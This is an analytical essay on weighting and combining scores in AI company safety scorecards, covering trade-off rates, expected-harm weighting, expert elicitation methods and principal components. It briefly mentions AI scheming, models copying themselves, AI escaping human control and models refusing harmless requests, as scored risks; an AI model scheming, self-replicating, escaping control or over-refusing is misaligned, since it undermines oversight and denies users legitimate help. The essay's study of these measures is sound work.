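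A component that correlates negatively with the others can have much less influence on a composite score than its weight suggests. Becker and colleagues also examined the Good Country Index, which gives equal weight to seven components. International peace and security had a seventh of the nominal weight but less than 2% of the influence, because countries that did well on it tended to do badly on the other six. AI scorecards could have the same problem if they added a domain in which the more open companies did worse. The European Commission's *10 Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators and Scoreboards* advises designers to consider whether their weights should take correlations into account. For negative correlations, Becker and colleagues cite an earlier review of a sustainability index, which advises publishing the scores side by side instead of combining them.

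## The value judgements behind the weights

Assessors can calculate how much each domain influences a composite score, but how much it should influence the score is a value judgement. Their answer depends on which harms they think matter most, how likely they think those harms are, and what they want the score to do, so two people who agree on every fact about a company can still want different weights.

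### Weights as trade-off rates

Readers tend to take a weight as a statement of importance, so that a domain with 20% seems twice as important as one with 10%. In a weighted mean, weights have a more exact meaning. Suppose a company's score changes by Δxᵢ in domain i and by Δxⱼ in domain j, and nothing else changes. The composite stays the same if

wᵢΔxᵢ + wⱼΔxⱼ = 0, which means Δxᵢ = −(wⱼ / wᵢ) Δxⱼ

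The ratio wⱼ / wᵢ is the *trade-off rate*, the number of points in domain i that make up for the loss of one point in domain j. AI Lab Watch gives scheming risk prevention a weight of 21% and planning a weight of 6%, so a company that loses one point for scheming needs 3.5 more points for planning to keep the same total.

Because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) weights the six domains of its index equally, every trade-off rate in the index is one to one. For example, FLI reports that Google DeepMind publishes neither its system prompts nor a specification of how its models should behave. If the company published both and its grade for Information Sharing rose from B- to A-, it would gain one point in that domain. Its D for Existential Safety comes from its research record and its support for outside researchers, since the reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three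 leading companies. If it ended that research and support and its grade fell to an F, it would lose one point in that domain. Together, the two changes would leave its composite unchanged, based on the letter values (own calculation).

Whether that trade is acceptable depends on what one thinks of the research. Someone who sees the research as the main protection against losing control of advanced AI would find the trade absurd. It might bother one of FLI's reviewers less, since that reviewer argued that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

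The trade-off rate between two domains depends on what one point stands for in each, not just on which domain is more important in general. If a company can gain a point for existential safety by publishing a thin strategy document, but can gain a point for information sharing only by reporting serious incidents to governments, the second point may well be worth more, even to someone who thinks extinction is the more important subject. Assessors therefore need to fix the scale before they set the weights. If they change the scale later and keep the weights, they change the trade-off rates, as min-max scaling did in the earlier example.

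The weights on AI Lab Watch are harder to read as trade-off rates because they also reflect how much signal the criteria provide. Security and misuse prevention each have a weight of 12%, but that doesn't show that Stein-Perlman would trade a point of one for a point of the other.

FLI justifies having an Existential Safety domain by pointing out that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover strategy for existential risk, and that researchers and governance experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have stressed the need to plan for it. This is a good reason to give the domain some weight, but it doesn't explain why the weight should be one sixth, and FLI gives no separate reason in its methodology for averaging the domains equally.

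### Weighting by expected harm

An assessor who wants a reason for a particular number could weight each domain by the harm that one more point would prevent. This depends on the probability of the harm (p), its severity (s) and the share of it that one more point removes (r):

value of one point in domain i = pᵢ × sᵢ × rᵢ

Dividing each value by the sum of all the values gives weights that add up to 1.

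In an invented example with two domains, harm from current products is certain and has a size of 1, while a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad. One more point for Current Harms removes 10% of the current harm, which is worth 1 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.1. One more point for Existential Safety removes 1% of the risk of catastrophe, lowering its probability from 10% to 9.9%, which is worth 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1. The weight of Existential Safety is then 1 / 1.1, or 91%. The table shows how this weight changes if the assumed probability is different or if a point removes only 0.1% of the risk.

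| Assumed probability of catastrophe | Weight of Existential Safety if one point removes 1% of the risk | Weight if one point removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% |

Under the first set of assumptions, equal weights are right only for someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is about 1%. The weights depend just as much on how severe the catastrophe is judged to be. Someone who also counts the future generations that would never exist might consider it a million times as bad as current harm. That person would give Existential Safety 99% of the weight even at a probability of 0.1%.

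AI Lab Watch is the scorecard closest to this position. Stein-Perlman says on the site that he worries about future AI causing an existential catastrophe, and he chose the categories accordingly. The misuse prevention category covers only catastrophic misuse, and the research category counts only work on extreme risks. But he doesn't publish a probability or severity for any risk, so nobody can check whether the 21% weight for scheming follows from his beliefs.

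Assessors who share Stein-Perlman's concern with catastrophe can still disagree about the weights. When he launched the first version of the scorecard, a critic complained that it was mostly about AI systems escaping human control, gave too little attention to biological attacks, and should have said so prominently. Stein-Perlman has since rewritten the content, but someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics would still want more than 12% for misuse prevention and probably less than 21% for scheming.

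The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the probability. The forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts should begin with how often something has happened before, so estimates of the existential threat from technology should start at zero. If the estimate stayed there, the formula would give Existential Safety no weight. The post doesn't quite go that far, since it acknowledges that the past is a limited guide. Even an estimate that starts at zero must be revised as the evidence changes. This particular record is also problematic because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived.

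Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", partly because of the physical limits such a system would have to overcome. That may be right, but it doesn't justify a low weight on its own, because a very small probability multiplied by a very large harm can still give a large product. A critic who wants a low weight has to say how small the probability is or reject multiplying it by the harm.

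I think the weaker point of the method is the effect of company practice.

The reviewers at the Future of Life Institute judged companies' attempts at existential safety "entirely inadequate". If the practices that earn points barely reduce the risk, a heavy weight rewards companies for work that does little good. In the table, dividing the effect by ten lowers the weight as much as dividing the probability by ten. One company's restraint may also achieve little if a competitor builds the dangerous system anyway.

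The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gets around the dispute over probability by holding companies to their own forecasts. In July 2025, it noted that companies claimed they would achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities in every area, within the decade, yet none scored above a D for existential safety. A company that says it will soon build AGI has little reason to object when assessors take the consequences seriously. The argument is weaker for Mistral, whose leaders play down the risks of frontier AI, and for companies that may be exaggerating their prospects to impress investors.

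### Priority for documented harm

Others would give the most weight to harm that has already happened to identifiable people. FLI's July 2026 edition has many examples. Adam Raine's family is suing OpenAI over his death, a jury finding on children's safety cost Meta $375 million, and xAI's Grok reportedly generated sexual images of minors on a large scale.

There is an evidential and a moral argument for giving priority to harms that have already happened. The evidence for these harms doesn't depend on a forecast, and assessors can look at what the company did before and after them. Morally, one might think that a company owes more to people it has hurt than to people it might hurt, so good planning for a future disaster shouldn't make up for past harm. This moral argument opposes letting one offset the other at all, so it concerns the rule for combining scores more than the weights.

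The dispute over whether to prioritize present harms or future risks predates the scorecards. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Researchers working on AI's effects on society objected that the letter drew attention to speculative risks and away from harm the industry was already causing. A Noema article similarly argues for prioritizing suffering from existing and soon-to-exist technologies. It adds that work on these tangible problems can also reduce existential risk, even if that risk is not made a global priority.

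AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes a milder position. The organisation says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that AGI and superintelligence receive when existing models already urgently need governance. This rules out a scorecard only about AGI, but the weight for existential safety could still be anywhere from small to quite large.

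These critics are mainly arguing about public attention, not scorecards. People can sometimes give more attention to both subjects, but a scorecard's weights have to add up to 1, so more weight for current harms always means less for something else.

Raising the weight of FLI's Current Harms domain might not give these critics what they want. If the domain counted for a third of the composite and its nine indicators counted equally, the four safety benchmarks would make up about 15% of the composite and the indicator on serious incidents less than 4% (own calculation). One of those benchmarks, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), tests models on violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. It includes a set of obviously harmful requests that gives only a rough lower bound on safety. Such tests measure how a model answers prepared prompts, not what happened to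 its users. An assessor who cares most about actual victims should therefore change the indicators before raising the weight.

A product with hundreds of millions of users will have more lawsuits and press coverage in its incident record than an equally careless product with few users. Using raw incident counts is appropriate if the score is supposed to measure total harm, but unfair if it is supposed to measure how careful a company is. Dividing incidents by the number of users would help, if companies published comparable figures.

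It is also getting harder to separate current harms from catastrophic ones. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and FLI's president, told Fortune (2025) that reported harms had made many people realise "this isn't the future we're talking about". Those harms included major cyberattacks and suicides that chatbots had allegedly encouraged. FLI scores tests of cyber-offence under Risk Assessment, alongside tests of whether a model can copy itself. One of its reviewers objected that companies' risk testing was disconnected from real risks, including death. An assessor who gave Risk Assessment less weight to favour present harms would therefore discount some of the evidence about them.

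### Priority for governance and transparency

A case for governance and transparency can appeal to both sides, because outsiders need them to check everything else. The Future of Life Institute can't independently verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Its panel argued that the credibility of frontier AI safety can no longer rest on self-governance and needs external verification.

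Recent events support the panel. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause, and OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group. A good policy is worth less if the people who wrote it can set it aside, which is a reason to give extra weight to whatever makes that difficult.

The expected-harm formula can include this argument. Governance isn't a harm with a probability of its own, but it may reduce several harms at once. The value of one point then becomes a sum over the harms k that it affects:

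value of one point in domain i = Σₖ pₖ × sₖ × rᵢₖ

Here rᵢₖ is the share of harm k that one more point in domain i removes. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a point for governance removes 3% of current harm and 0.5% of the risk of catastrophe. These are the resulting weights, with rounding:

| Assumed probability of catastrophe | Current Harms | Existential Safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
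| 10% | 6% | 61% | 33% |
| 1% | 36% | 36% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 69% | 7% | 24% |

The weights of the other two domains change a lot, while governance stays between 24% and 33%. These percentages come from invented effects, but any domain that helps against both kinds of harm keeps much of its value whichever kind matters more. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe may therefore still roughly agree on how much weight to give governance.

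However, written governance policies may not change what companies do. FLI's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had whistleblowing records that didn't match their policies. They were harshest on Meta, which has a reasonable policy but enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Weighting transparency heavily would also add to the double counting of openness.

Only some of FLI's transparency indicators make claims easier to check. Publishing a system prompt helps because outsiders can compare it with the model's behaviour, but endorsing a statement on superintelligence doesn't, though it may be worth rewarding for other reasons. Some of the best indicators for this purpose are in the Risk Assessment domain, where FLI asks whether outside experts review a company's safety evaluations. Almost no company gets a genuinely independent review. The argument from verification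 therefore supports giving more weight to particular indicators, whichever domain they are in, and only partly supports giving more weight to the Information Sharing domain.

Assessors could also discount claims that nobody has verified. Suppose a company claims a testing programme worth 80 points, and the assessors think there is an even chance that it is worth only 20. The expected score is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50, so a competitor with an audited score of 60 would rank higher. This method rewards verification in proportion to the value of what it confirms, but the assessors would have to defend their guess about how much each company exaggerates.

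### Equal weights as a compromise

If assessors can't agree on any of these grounds, they can weight all the domains equally. FLI and SaferAI both do this. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an index of AI models that also weights its four dimensions equally. Those dimensions are drawn from the EU AI Act, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and the group's own testing protocols.

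Equal weights are easy to explain, and they make it harder for assessors to favour a company by adjusting the percentages. They may also make a scorecard more acceptable to people with different views. The critic of the first AI Lab Watch scorecard thought it was too idiosyncratic to put social pressure on companies. A company can dismiss a low score more easily if it can blame the assessor's unusual priorities.

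Equal domain weights can still favour one side of a disagreement about which risks matter most. Suppose one camp worries most about catastrophe, another about documented harm, and a third about governance and openness. A fair compromise might give each camp a third of the composite. FLI has three domains on catastrophic risk, one on current harms and two on governance and openness, so its equal weights give the camps about 50%, 17% and 33%. Giving each camp a third would mean raising Current Harms to 33%, lowering each of the three catastrophe domains to 11%, and leaving the other two at 17% (own calculation).

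People concerned with current harms could reasonably object to the present weighting. FLI could reply that catastrophic risk deserves half the weight, but then it would be defending a view about harm, and equal weighting would no longer be a neutral compromise. Using legal sources, as EuroSafeAI does, has a similar limit. The law can give assessors good reasons to include a dimension such as privacy, but it doesn't specify how much weight that dimension should get.

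Equal weights still make sense as a starting point when assessors have no good evidence for other weights. They need a reason, as any weights do, and disagreement among the assessors is an acceptable one if they disclose it and check that their choice of domains doesn't favour one side.

### Why a ranking of risks does not give weights

Assessors could instead ask experts or the public which AI risks worry them most. The answers would be useful but wouldn't give weights for company practices.

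*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used interviews instead of a conventional survey to capture ideas too vague or intuitive to fit into survey categories. The interviewer asked when AI might do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than people, whether AI could bring about an existential catastrophe, and how that would most likely happen. Complete answers would help an assessor choose p in the expected-harm formula and decide which scenarios to cover, but the assessor would still need to know how bad each outcome would be and how much one more point in a domain would reduce the risk.

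A ranking contains even less information than a set of probabilities. If 60% of respondents ranked misinformation first and 40% ranked engineered pandemics first, setting the weights at 60% and 40% would treat the share of respondents who chose each risk as a measure of its size. The percentages would be the same whether everyone thought the two risks nearly equal or the second group thought pandemics a thousand times worse.

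Risks and domains are also different kinds of things. Respondents might well rank job losses first, but a better whistleblowing policy or a stricter test for biological weapons would do little to prevent them. Governance isn't a risk, so it wouldn't appear in the ranking and would get a weight of zero.

The weights also depend on who is surveyed. A sample of AI safety researchers contains many people who chose the field because they were already worried about catastrophe, while the general public has less reason to follow technical arguments about it. Averaging the two groups' answers doesn't necessarily produce a reasonable view. If half the respondents want 90% of the weight on catastrophe and the other half want 10%, the average is 50%, which no respondent chose. A survey could get closer to usable weights by describing specific improvements in two domains and asking respondents to choose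 between them, and established techniques exist for this.

### Different purposes need different weights

People who agree about the harms may still need different weights if they want the score for different purposes. A measure of risk should depend on what a company's models can do as well as on its precautions, whereas FLI's index measures practices. DeepSeek got an F overall, although it had no model in the top ten when FLI chose the companies. Anthropic, whose Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, came first. Anthropic could have the best precautions in the industry and still pose more danger than DeepSeek because its models are more capable.

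Absolute risk is even harder to infer from a grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that good grades mean a system presents no more risk than a reference group of accessible models on the hazards tested, "not that it is risk free". Company rankings have the same problem, since the top-ranked company can still cause a catastrophe.

A score meant to improve companies' behaviour needs weights that reward the most useful next step. Tegmark said the purpose of FLI's first index was "not to shame anybody", as quoted in *Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post about the grades. If the aim is instead to improve behaviour, assessors should ask what a company would do to gain a point. Signing a code of practice costs much less than commissioning an independent audit, so if both earn the same credit, a company that only wants a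 better grade will sign the code. Assessors could give the audit more weight because it does more good, but giving it more weight merely because it costs more would reward expensive measures that don't work.

Stein-Perlman told Akash, in *Akash's Shortform*, that he wished people saw this kind of work more as "evaluation" than "criticism", and that evaluation has to be accurate. Accuracy can conflict with encouraging companies. An assessor who wants to encourage a company might give generous credit for a weak first safety framework that would earn very little if the aim were to describe the company's precautions accurately.

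Buyers have narrower interests. AI Lab Watch gives 14% of its total weight to boosting safety research, which includes publishing it for other companies to use and mentoring outside researchers. This may be very good for the world, but it does little for a hospital choosing a chatbot. The hospital would care more about privacy and how the model responds to distressed patients.

A complaint that a scorecard doesn't fit a company may therefore be about its purpose rather than its weights. After Mistral came last in July 2026, it told AFP, in a story published by NDTV, that FLI's framework wasn't suited to how it develops models. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Different weights would hardly help it, because no company has a lower letter grade than Mistral in any domain. To improve its position, Mistral would have to change its practices or persuade FLI to measure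 something else.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) shows how an index's purpose can shape its weights. Its safety index rates models, not companies, and is meant to help users and decision-makers choose a suitable one. It combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones on similar subjects. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. Artificial Analysis therefore averages the two rates, but it gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

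In an invented example, Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 85% and answers 90%. With equal weights, A scores 82.5 and B scores 87.5. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, both score 86.7, because A's 10-point lead on the first measure offsets its 20-point deficit on the second.

Whether two to one is a good rate depends on who uses the model. Suppose that one in every 1,000 requests on these sensitive subjects is harmful. Per 1,000 requests, A would refuse about 200 more harmless ones than B and answer 0.1 fewer harmful ones. Choosing A makes sense if one harmful answer is worse than about 2,000 unnecessary refusals, which may well be true of instructions that could help someone build a weapon but clearly isn't true of a mildly offensive joke.

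The justification for preferring refusals therefore depends on the index's narrow scope. Artificial Analysis leaves out subjects on which the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, and those that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy, but it plans to add them later. Wrongly refusing a question about a contested political subject can be as serious a failure as answering it badly, so the preference would need a new justification once the index covers these subjects.

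Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than 1,000 test prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, pairs each malicious prompt with a harmless one. It gives each model separate scores for risky answers and unnecessary refusals. The ranking uses only the first score, with the second in brackets beside it. A model that refused everything could therefore come first, but buyers would see from the second score that it refused harmless requests too.

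## Methods for setting the weights

Assessors need a procedure to turn their view of the harms into numbers. The handbook by Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008), published by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats all weights as value judgements, however technical the method behind them. In its worked example, an index of technology in 23 countries, an indicator on universities gets 13% of the weight under equal weighting and 25% when experts compare the indicators in pairs. South Korea ranks fifth under equal weighting and second under the experts' weights. Finland ranks first under all five methods in the comparison.

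### Equal weights

The classic defence of equal weights is Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which is about predicting outcomes. In one example, the ratings that a University of Oregon committee gave applicants for graduate study in psychology had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that teaching staff later gave the same students, although this comparison covered just 23 people. A model that added up test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college did better. Its correlation with the later ratings was 0.48 with equal weights, and 0.38 with weights fitted to one part of the data and tested on another. In all five datasets that Dawes compares, equal weights predicted better than the average human judge.

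Fitted weights do badly in small samples because they pick up chance patterns. Dawes says they need at least 15 to 20 observations per variable to beat equal weights. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) index has six domains, so it would need at least 90 to 120 companies, but it covers nine.

Equal weights also distort the composite score only slightly when they are wrong. If two variables are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first twice and a score that counts the second twice still have a correlation of 0.80. If the variables have a correlation of 0.60, the lowest between any two FLI domains, the correlation between the scores is 0.95 (own calculation). Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that many sets of weights near the best one give almost the same result.

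This argument applies only partly to a safety score. Dawes could check his models against what happened to the students, but there is no agreed outcome to check a safety score against. He does recommend simple models even for outcomes nobody can measure, such as a student's long-term professional fulfilment, as long as it's clear which direction is good for each variable. But that case still has a single outcome to predict, whereas people who disagree about current harms and extinction want the score to track different things. A flat maximum means that many sets of weights predict one outcome about equally well, which doesn't help people decide which outcome the score should track.

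Dawes also describes a case that is closer to a dispute about values. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and policymakers couldn't agree how to weight its power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Two researchers had ballistics experts score the bullets on all three criteria and weighted the scores equally. All parties accepted the result, but the chosen bullet was better than the existing one at both stopping people and avoiding injury, so nobody had to trade one for the other. Equal weights are harder to defend when companies do better in different domains and the weights determine which company ranks higher.

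Dawes's method also requires standardised variables, and FLI's letter grades are not standardised. The OECD warns that equal weights can hide the lack of any basis for choosing them, so assessors who use them should say whether they considered alternatives.

### Dividing 100 points

The simplest way to collect expert opinion is to give each expert 100 points to divide among the domains and then average the answers. The OECD calls this the budget allocation process. Organisers can show the experts the averages and repeat the exercise until the answers converge.

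The method is quick, and anyone can follow it. It works for up to about 10 or 12 items, because people find it hard to keep track of more. FLI's six domains fit within that limit, but experts would have to divide points among its 37 indicators one domain at a time.

When experts set the weights, the OECD advises against using specialists in a single indicator. For example, biodiversity experts should weight a biodiversity index, not ornithologists. At the top level of an index, where the choice is between economic, social and environmental goals, the OECD considers ordinary voters the right experts. By that reasoning, researchers who study deceptive AI could help to weight the indicators within Existential Safety, but they have no special authority on how much that domain should count relative to Current Harms.

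Experts may also give more points to whatever they think needs attention soonest. An expert who believes that companies neglect whistleblowers might give governance 40 points to draw attention to the problem, even if improving governance would prevent less harm than improving another domain. Repeating the exercise until the experts agree can show readers a consensus that didn't exist at the start, since some experts may simply give in.

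### Comparing domains in pairs

In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare two domains at a time and say which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (nine times as important). Six domains need 15 comparisons. Five would be enough to set the weights, but the other ten show whether an expert's answers are consistent.

Suppose an expert says that existential safety is three times as important as governance, and governance twice as important as current harms. Existential safety should then be six times as important as current harms, but the expert says four. The method puts the answers into a table:

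| | Existential safety | Governance | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential safety | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Governance | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Current harms | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are the principal eigenvector of this table, scaled to add up to 1. With three domains, the same weights come from multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root, and dividing each result by the total of all three. The cube roots are 2.29, 0.87 and 0.50, so the weights are about 62%, 24% and 14%.

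The consistency check uses the table's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of domains, n, if the answers fit together perfectly and is higher if they don't:

consistency ratio = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / R

R is the average of the part in square brackets across randomly filled tables, about 0.58 for three domains. Here λ is 3.018 and the ratio is 0.02, well under the usual limit of 0.1. If the expert had rated existential safety and current harms equally important, the ratio would have been 0.32, and the assessors should have asked the expert to reconsider (own calculations).

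A low ratio shows only that the expert's answers agree with each other, so someone who consistently rates whistleblower protection as worthless passes the check. The scale also stops at 9, which is too low for some views in this debate. In the earlier example of weighting by expected harm, a 10% chance of catastrophe made a point for existential safety worth ten times a point for current harms.

### Swing weights

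Both of these methods are based on how important a domain is and don't account for how far apart the companies are on it. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states that each weight in a weighted sum must be proportional to the value of one more unit on the corresponding scale.

In swing weighting, experts compare specific improvements. They imagine a company with the worst observed score in every domain and choose the domain they would first raise to the best observed score. That change, or "swing", gets 100 points, and they score the other swings relative to it. The UK government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* calls this step "the critical element" of the analysis.

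The ranges in this example are from FLI's July 2026 grades, and the expert's points are invented:

| Domain | Worst to best grade | Range in grade points | Swing points | Normalised weight | Swing points per grade point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance & Accountability | F to B | 3.0 | 100 | 39.2% | 33 |
| Current Harms | F to B- | 2.7 | 90 | 35.3% | 33 |
| Existential Safety | F to D+ | 1.3 | 65 | 25.5% | 50 |

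The points add up to 255, so governance gets 100 / 255 = 39.2%. These normalised weights apply to scores scaled from 0 for the worst company to 1 for the best. To weight FLI's grade points instead, assessors must divide each domain's swing points by its range, as in the last column, and normalise again. The weights then become 29%, 29% and 43%. Existential Safety has the lowest weight in the first set and the highest in the second, but both sets reflect the same expert judgement that one grade point in Existential Safety is worth one and a half times a grade point in either of the other domains.

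If the assessors had asked the same expert only how important the domains are, the expert might well have answered 43% for Existential Safety and 29% for each of the others. If the assessors then used those figures to weight scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a rise from F to D+ in Existential Safety would count for more than a rise from F to B in governance. One grade point of Existential Safety would be worth about 3.5 grade points of governance, more than twice what the expert meant (own calculation).

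The size of the error depends on the companies' grades. If one of them earned a B for Existential Safety, the range would grow from 1.3 to 3.0 points, the swing would be worth 65 × 3.0 / 1.3 = 150 points, and the normalised weight would rise to 44%. An expert who thinks only about importance would have no reason to change their answer.

Experiments suggest that people make this mistake. Fischer (1995) compared three methods and found that direct importance weights didn't change with the range of outcomes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights to the range, but by less than the theory requires. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that the analytic hierarchy process is significantly less sensitive to the range than swing weighting. Parnell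 and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts also set weights by importance alone.

An older study is more favorable to asking people for weights directly. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded from two experiments that people judge importance with a plausible range in mind and are unwilling to change their weights after a fairly artificial change in the options. If so, direct weights may work tolerably on an absolute scale, where the range is fixed, provided that everyone imagines the same range. Assessors can ensure this by describing the range.

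An expert using swing weighting can't value a move from F to D+ without knowing what the company did to earn it, so assessors have to describe both grades in terms of actual practices. The method assumes that each step within the range is worth the same, although the first dangerous-capability test may be worth much more than the tenth. Assessors also have to update the normalised weights whenever the best or worst score changes. They can avoid this by asking about the whole scale, from no safety practice to full marks, but no company has come close to full marks in Existential Safety, so experts would be valuing something they have never seen.

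Conjoint analysis measures the same trade-offs indirectly. Respondents choose between complete profiles, such as a company with a strong audit but weak incident reporting and one with the reverse, and a statistical model estimates the weights implied by their choices. The method needs a large sample, so it suits a survey of the public better than a panel of seven.

### Principal components

Assessors can also derive weights from the scores themselves. Principal components analysis finds the weighted combination of domains that accounts for the most variation between companies. Each domain's correlation with that combination is its loading. In the OECD handbook's method, the domain weights are the squared loadings, scaled to add up to 1. If one combination accounts for too little of the variation, assessors add more, usually until together they account for over 60%.

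In FLI's July 2026 grades, the first combination accounts for 88% of the variation. The resulting weights are 18.6% for Information Sharing, between 17% and 18% for four other domains, and 12.4% for Current Harms. These weights are approximate because we calculated them from the printed letter grades.

This calculation does not measure harm. Current Harms gets the lowest weight because companies' grades there are the hardest to predict from their other grades. That is a reason for readers to look at the domain more closely, since it contains information that the others don't. If FLI split Information Sharing into two domains whose scores rose and fell together, both would get high weights because they duplicated each other.

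According to the OECD handbook, weights derived from principal components correct for overlap between indicators and don't measure importance. They are also unstable. In the handbook's technology example, the universities indicator has a weight of 16% under one extraction method and 2% under another. With only nine companies, a single new grade could move the weights noticeably. Principal components are useful for finding overlapping domains, but they don't justify choosing one set of weights over another.

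### Benefit of the doubt

"Benefit of the doubt" weighting lets every company have the weights that suit it best. For each possible set of weights, the method divides a company's weighted mean by the highest weighted mean that any company gets with those same weights. The company keeps its best result:

score of company c = the maximum, over all weights w, of Σ wᵢxᵢ(c) / maxₖ Σ wᵢxᵢ(k)

Here xᵢ(c) is company c's score in domain i, and k runs over all the companies. These are the results for the top four companies in the assessment of twelve frameworks by Stelling and colleagues (own calculation; rounding in the published scores could shift the last two columns by a few points):

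| Company | Published score, equal weights | Benefit of the doubt, no limits | Benefit of the doubt, at least 20% on each dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| G42 | 24% | 81% | 73% |
| Meta | 21% | 96% | 70% |

Meta gains the most. Its best weights put everything on risk analysis and evaluation, where it scored 27% and the leader, OpenAI, scored 28%, so Meta gets 27 / 28, or 96%. OpenAI is ahead of Meta in all four dimensions, including by 18 points in risk treatment and 20 in risk governance, but those gaps don't affect Meta's score because both dimensions have zero weight. A company with 29% for risk analysis and evaluation and zero in the other three dimensions would get 100%.

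Limits on the weights reduce the effect. If every dimension must have at least 20%, Meta can put no more than 40% on risk analysis, and its score falls to 70%. With a minimum of 25%, the four dimensions would have equal weights again. The choice of minimum therefore affects scores much as the choice of weights does in other methods, and assessors have to justify it in the same way. The OECD also describes a version that limits the share of each company's final score that may come from any one indicator.

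This method gives each company the weights that maximize its score, so no company can complain about its weights. But since the weights differ between companies, the scores no longer measure the same thing. They also tend to reward companies for staying as they are, because the most weight goes to what a company already does well. This is a serious fault in a safety score, because a company could ignore its worst weakness without lowering its score.

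The method is more useful for checking complaints about the weights. Cohere came last in the assessment, and even with the weights that favour it most, it gets only about 29% (own calculation). Cohere might reasonably dispute the criteria or how the researchers read its framework, but it can't blame its low score on the weights of the four dimensions.

### What the AI scorecards do

None of the three AI safety scorecards describes using any of the expert methods above. SaferAI comes closest to asking directly about importance, but Stelling and colleagues describe no procedure for setting the criterion weights beyond their own judgement, so readers can't see how they arrived at a particular weight.

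Those weights make sense if the researchers were considering the whole scale from 0 to 100%, which would fit their aim of measuring companies against an ideal. They are less useful for comparing companies with each other. For example, no company scored above 10% for having a process to identify unknown kinds of risk, so a heavy weight on that criterion does little to separate their overall scores.

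Reviewers at the Future of Life Institute combine between four and ten indicators in their heads for each grade. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information. His evidence suggests that the reviewers' judgement is more reliable on single indicators than on whole domains, but it is about prediction, so it doesn't prove that their grades are poor. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping grades consistent across the panel.

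Outsiders can't recover the reviewers' weights from the grades. Dawes describes estimating an expert's weights by fitting a linear model to their past judgements, but nine companies are far too few for this. FLI could instead ask each reviewer to divide 100 points among the indicators of a domain before grading it. It could then publish the average and range of the answers without revealing any reviewer's grades.

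AI Lab Watch's category weights are public, but Stein-Perlman set them alone, so there are no other people's weights to compare them with to see how much they depend on his outlook. He also partly bases them on the quality of the available data. The OECD warns that giving more weight to better data favours whatever is easy to measure, which on AI Lab Watch would lower the weight of a hard-to-measure category such as security.

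For outsiders to check its weights, a scorecard would have to record:

- the exact question that the weighters answered, including the levels of performance they were comparing
- who answered, with their expertise and any ties to the companies
- each person's original answers, without names if necessary, and any changes after discussion
- the calculation that turned the answers into weights, including any limits and the treatment of inconsistent answers
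- the date on which the weights became final, and whether the weighters had already seen the scores.

With the panel's original answers, readers could tell whether its members agreed on 25% for a domain or were split between 5% and 45%. The date when the weights were set matters because anyone who has seen the scores can work out which weights would put a favoured company ahead. SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework and then assessed it, says it keeps its method fixed over time. A dated record of weights set before the scoring would let readers confirm that the weights were not chosen with G42's scores in view.

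## Deciding whether strength in one domain can offset weakness in another

Weights set the rate at which points in one domain make up for points lost in another. In a weighted mean, that rate stays the same however low the weaker score is, so a fall from 80 to 79 in a domain lowers the composite score as much as a fall from 1 to 0. Assessors who think the second fall is worse need another rule for combining the scores. The choice of rule can change which company ranks first, even if the weights stay the same.

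### From the average to the minimum

Statisticians call the weighted mean used so far the arithmetic mean, because it adds the weighted scores. The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores, with the weights as exponents:

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

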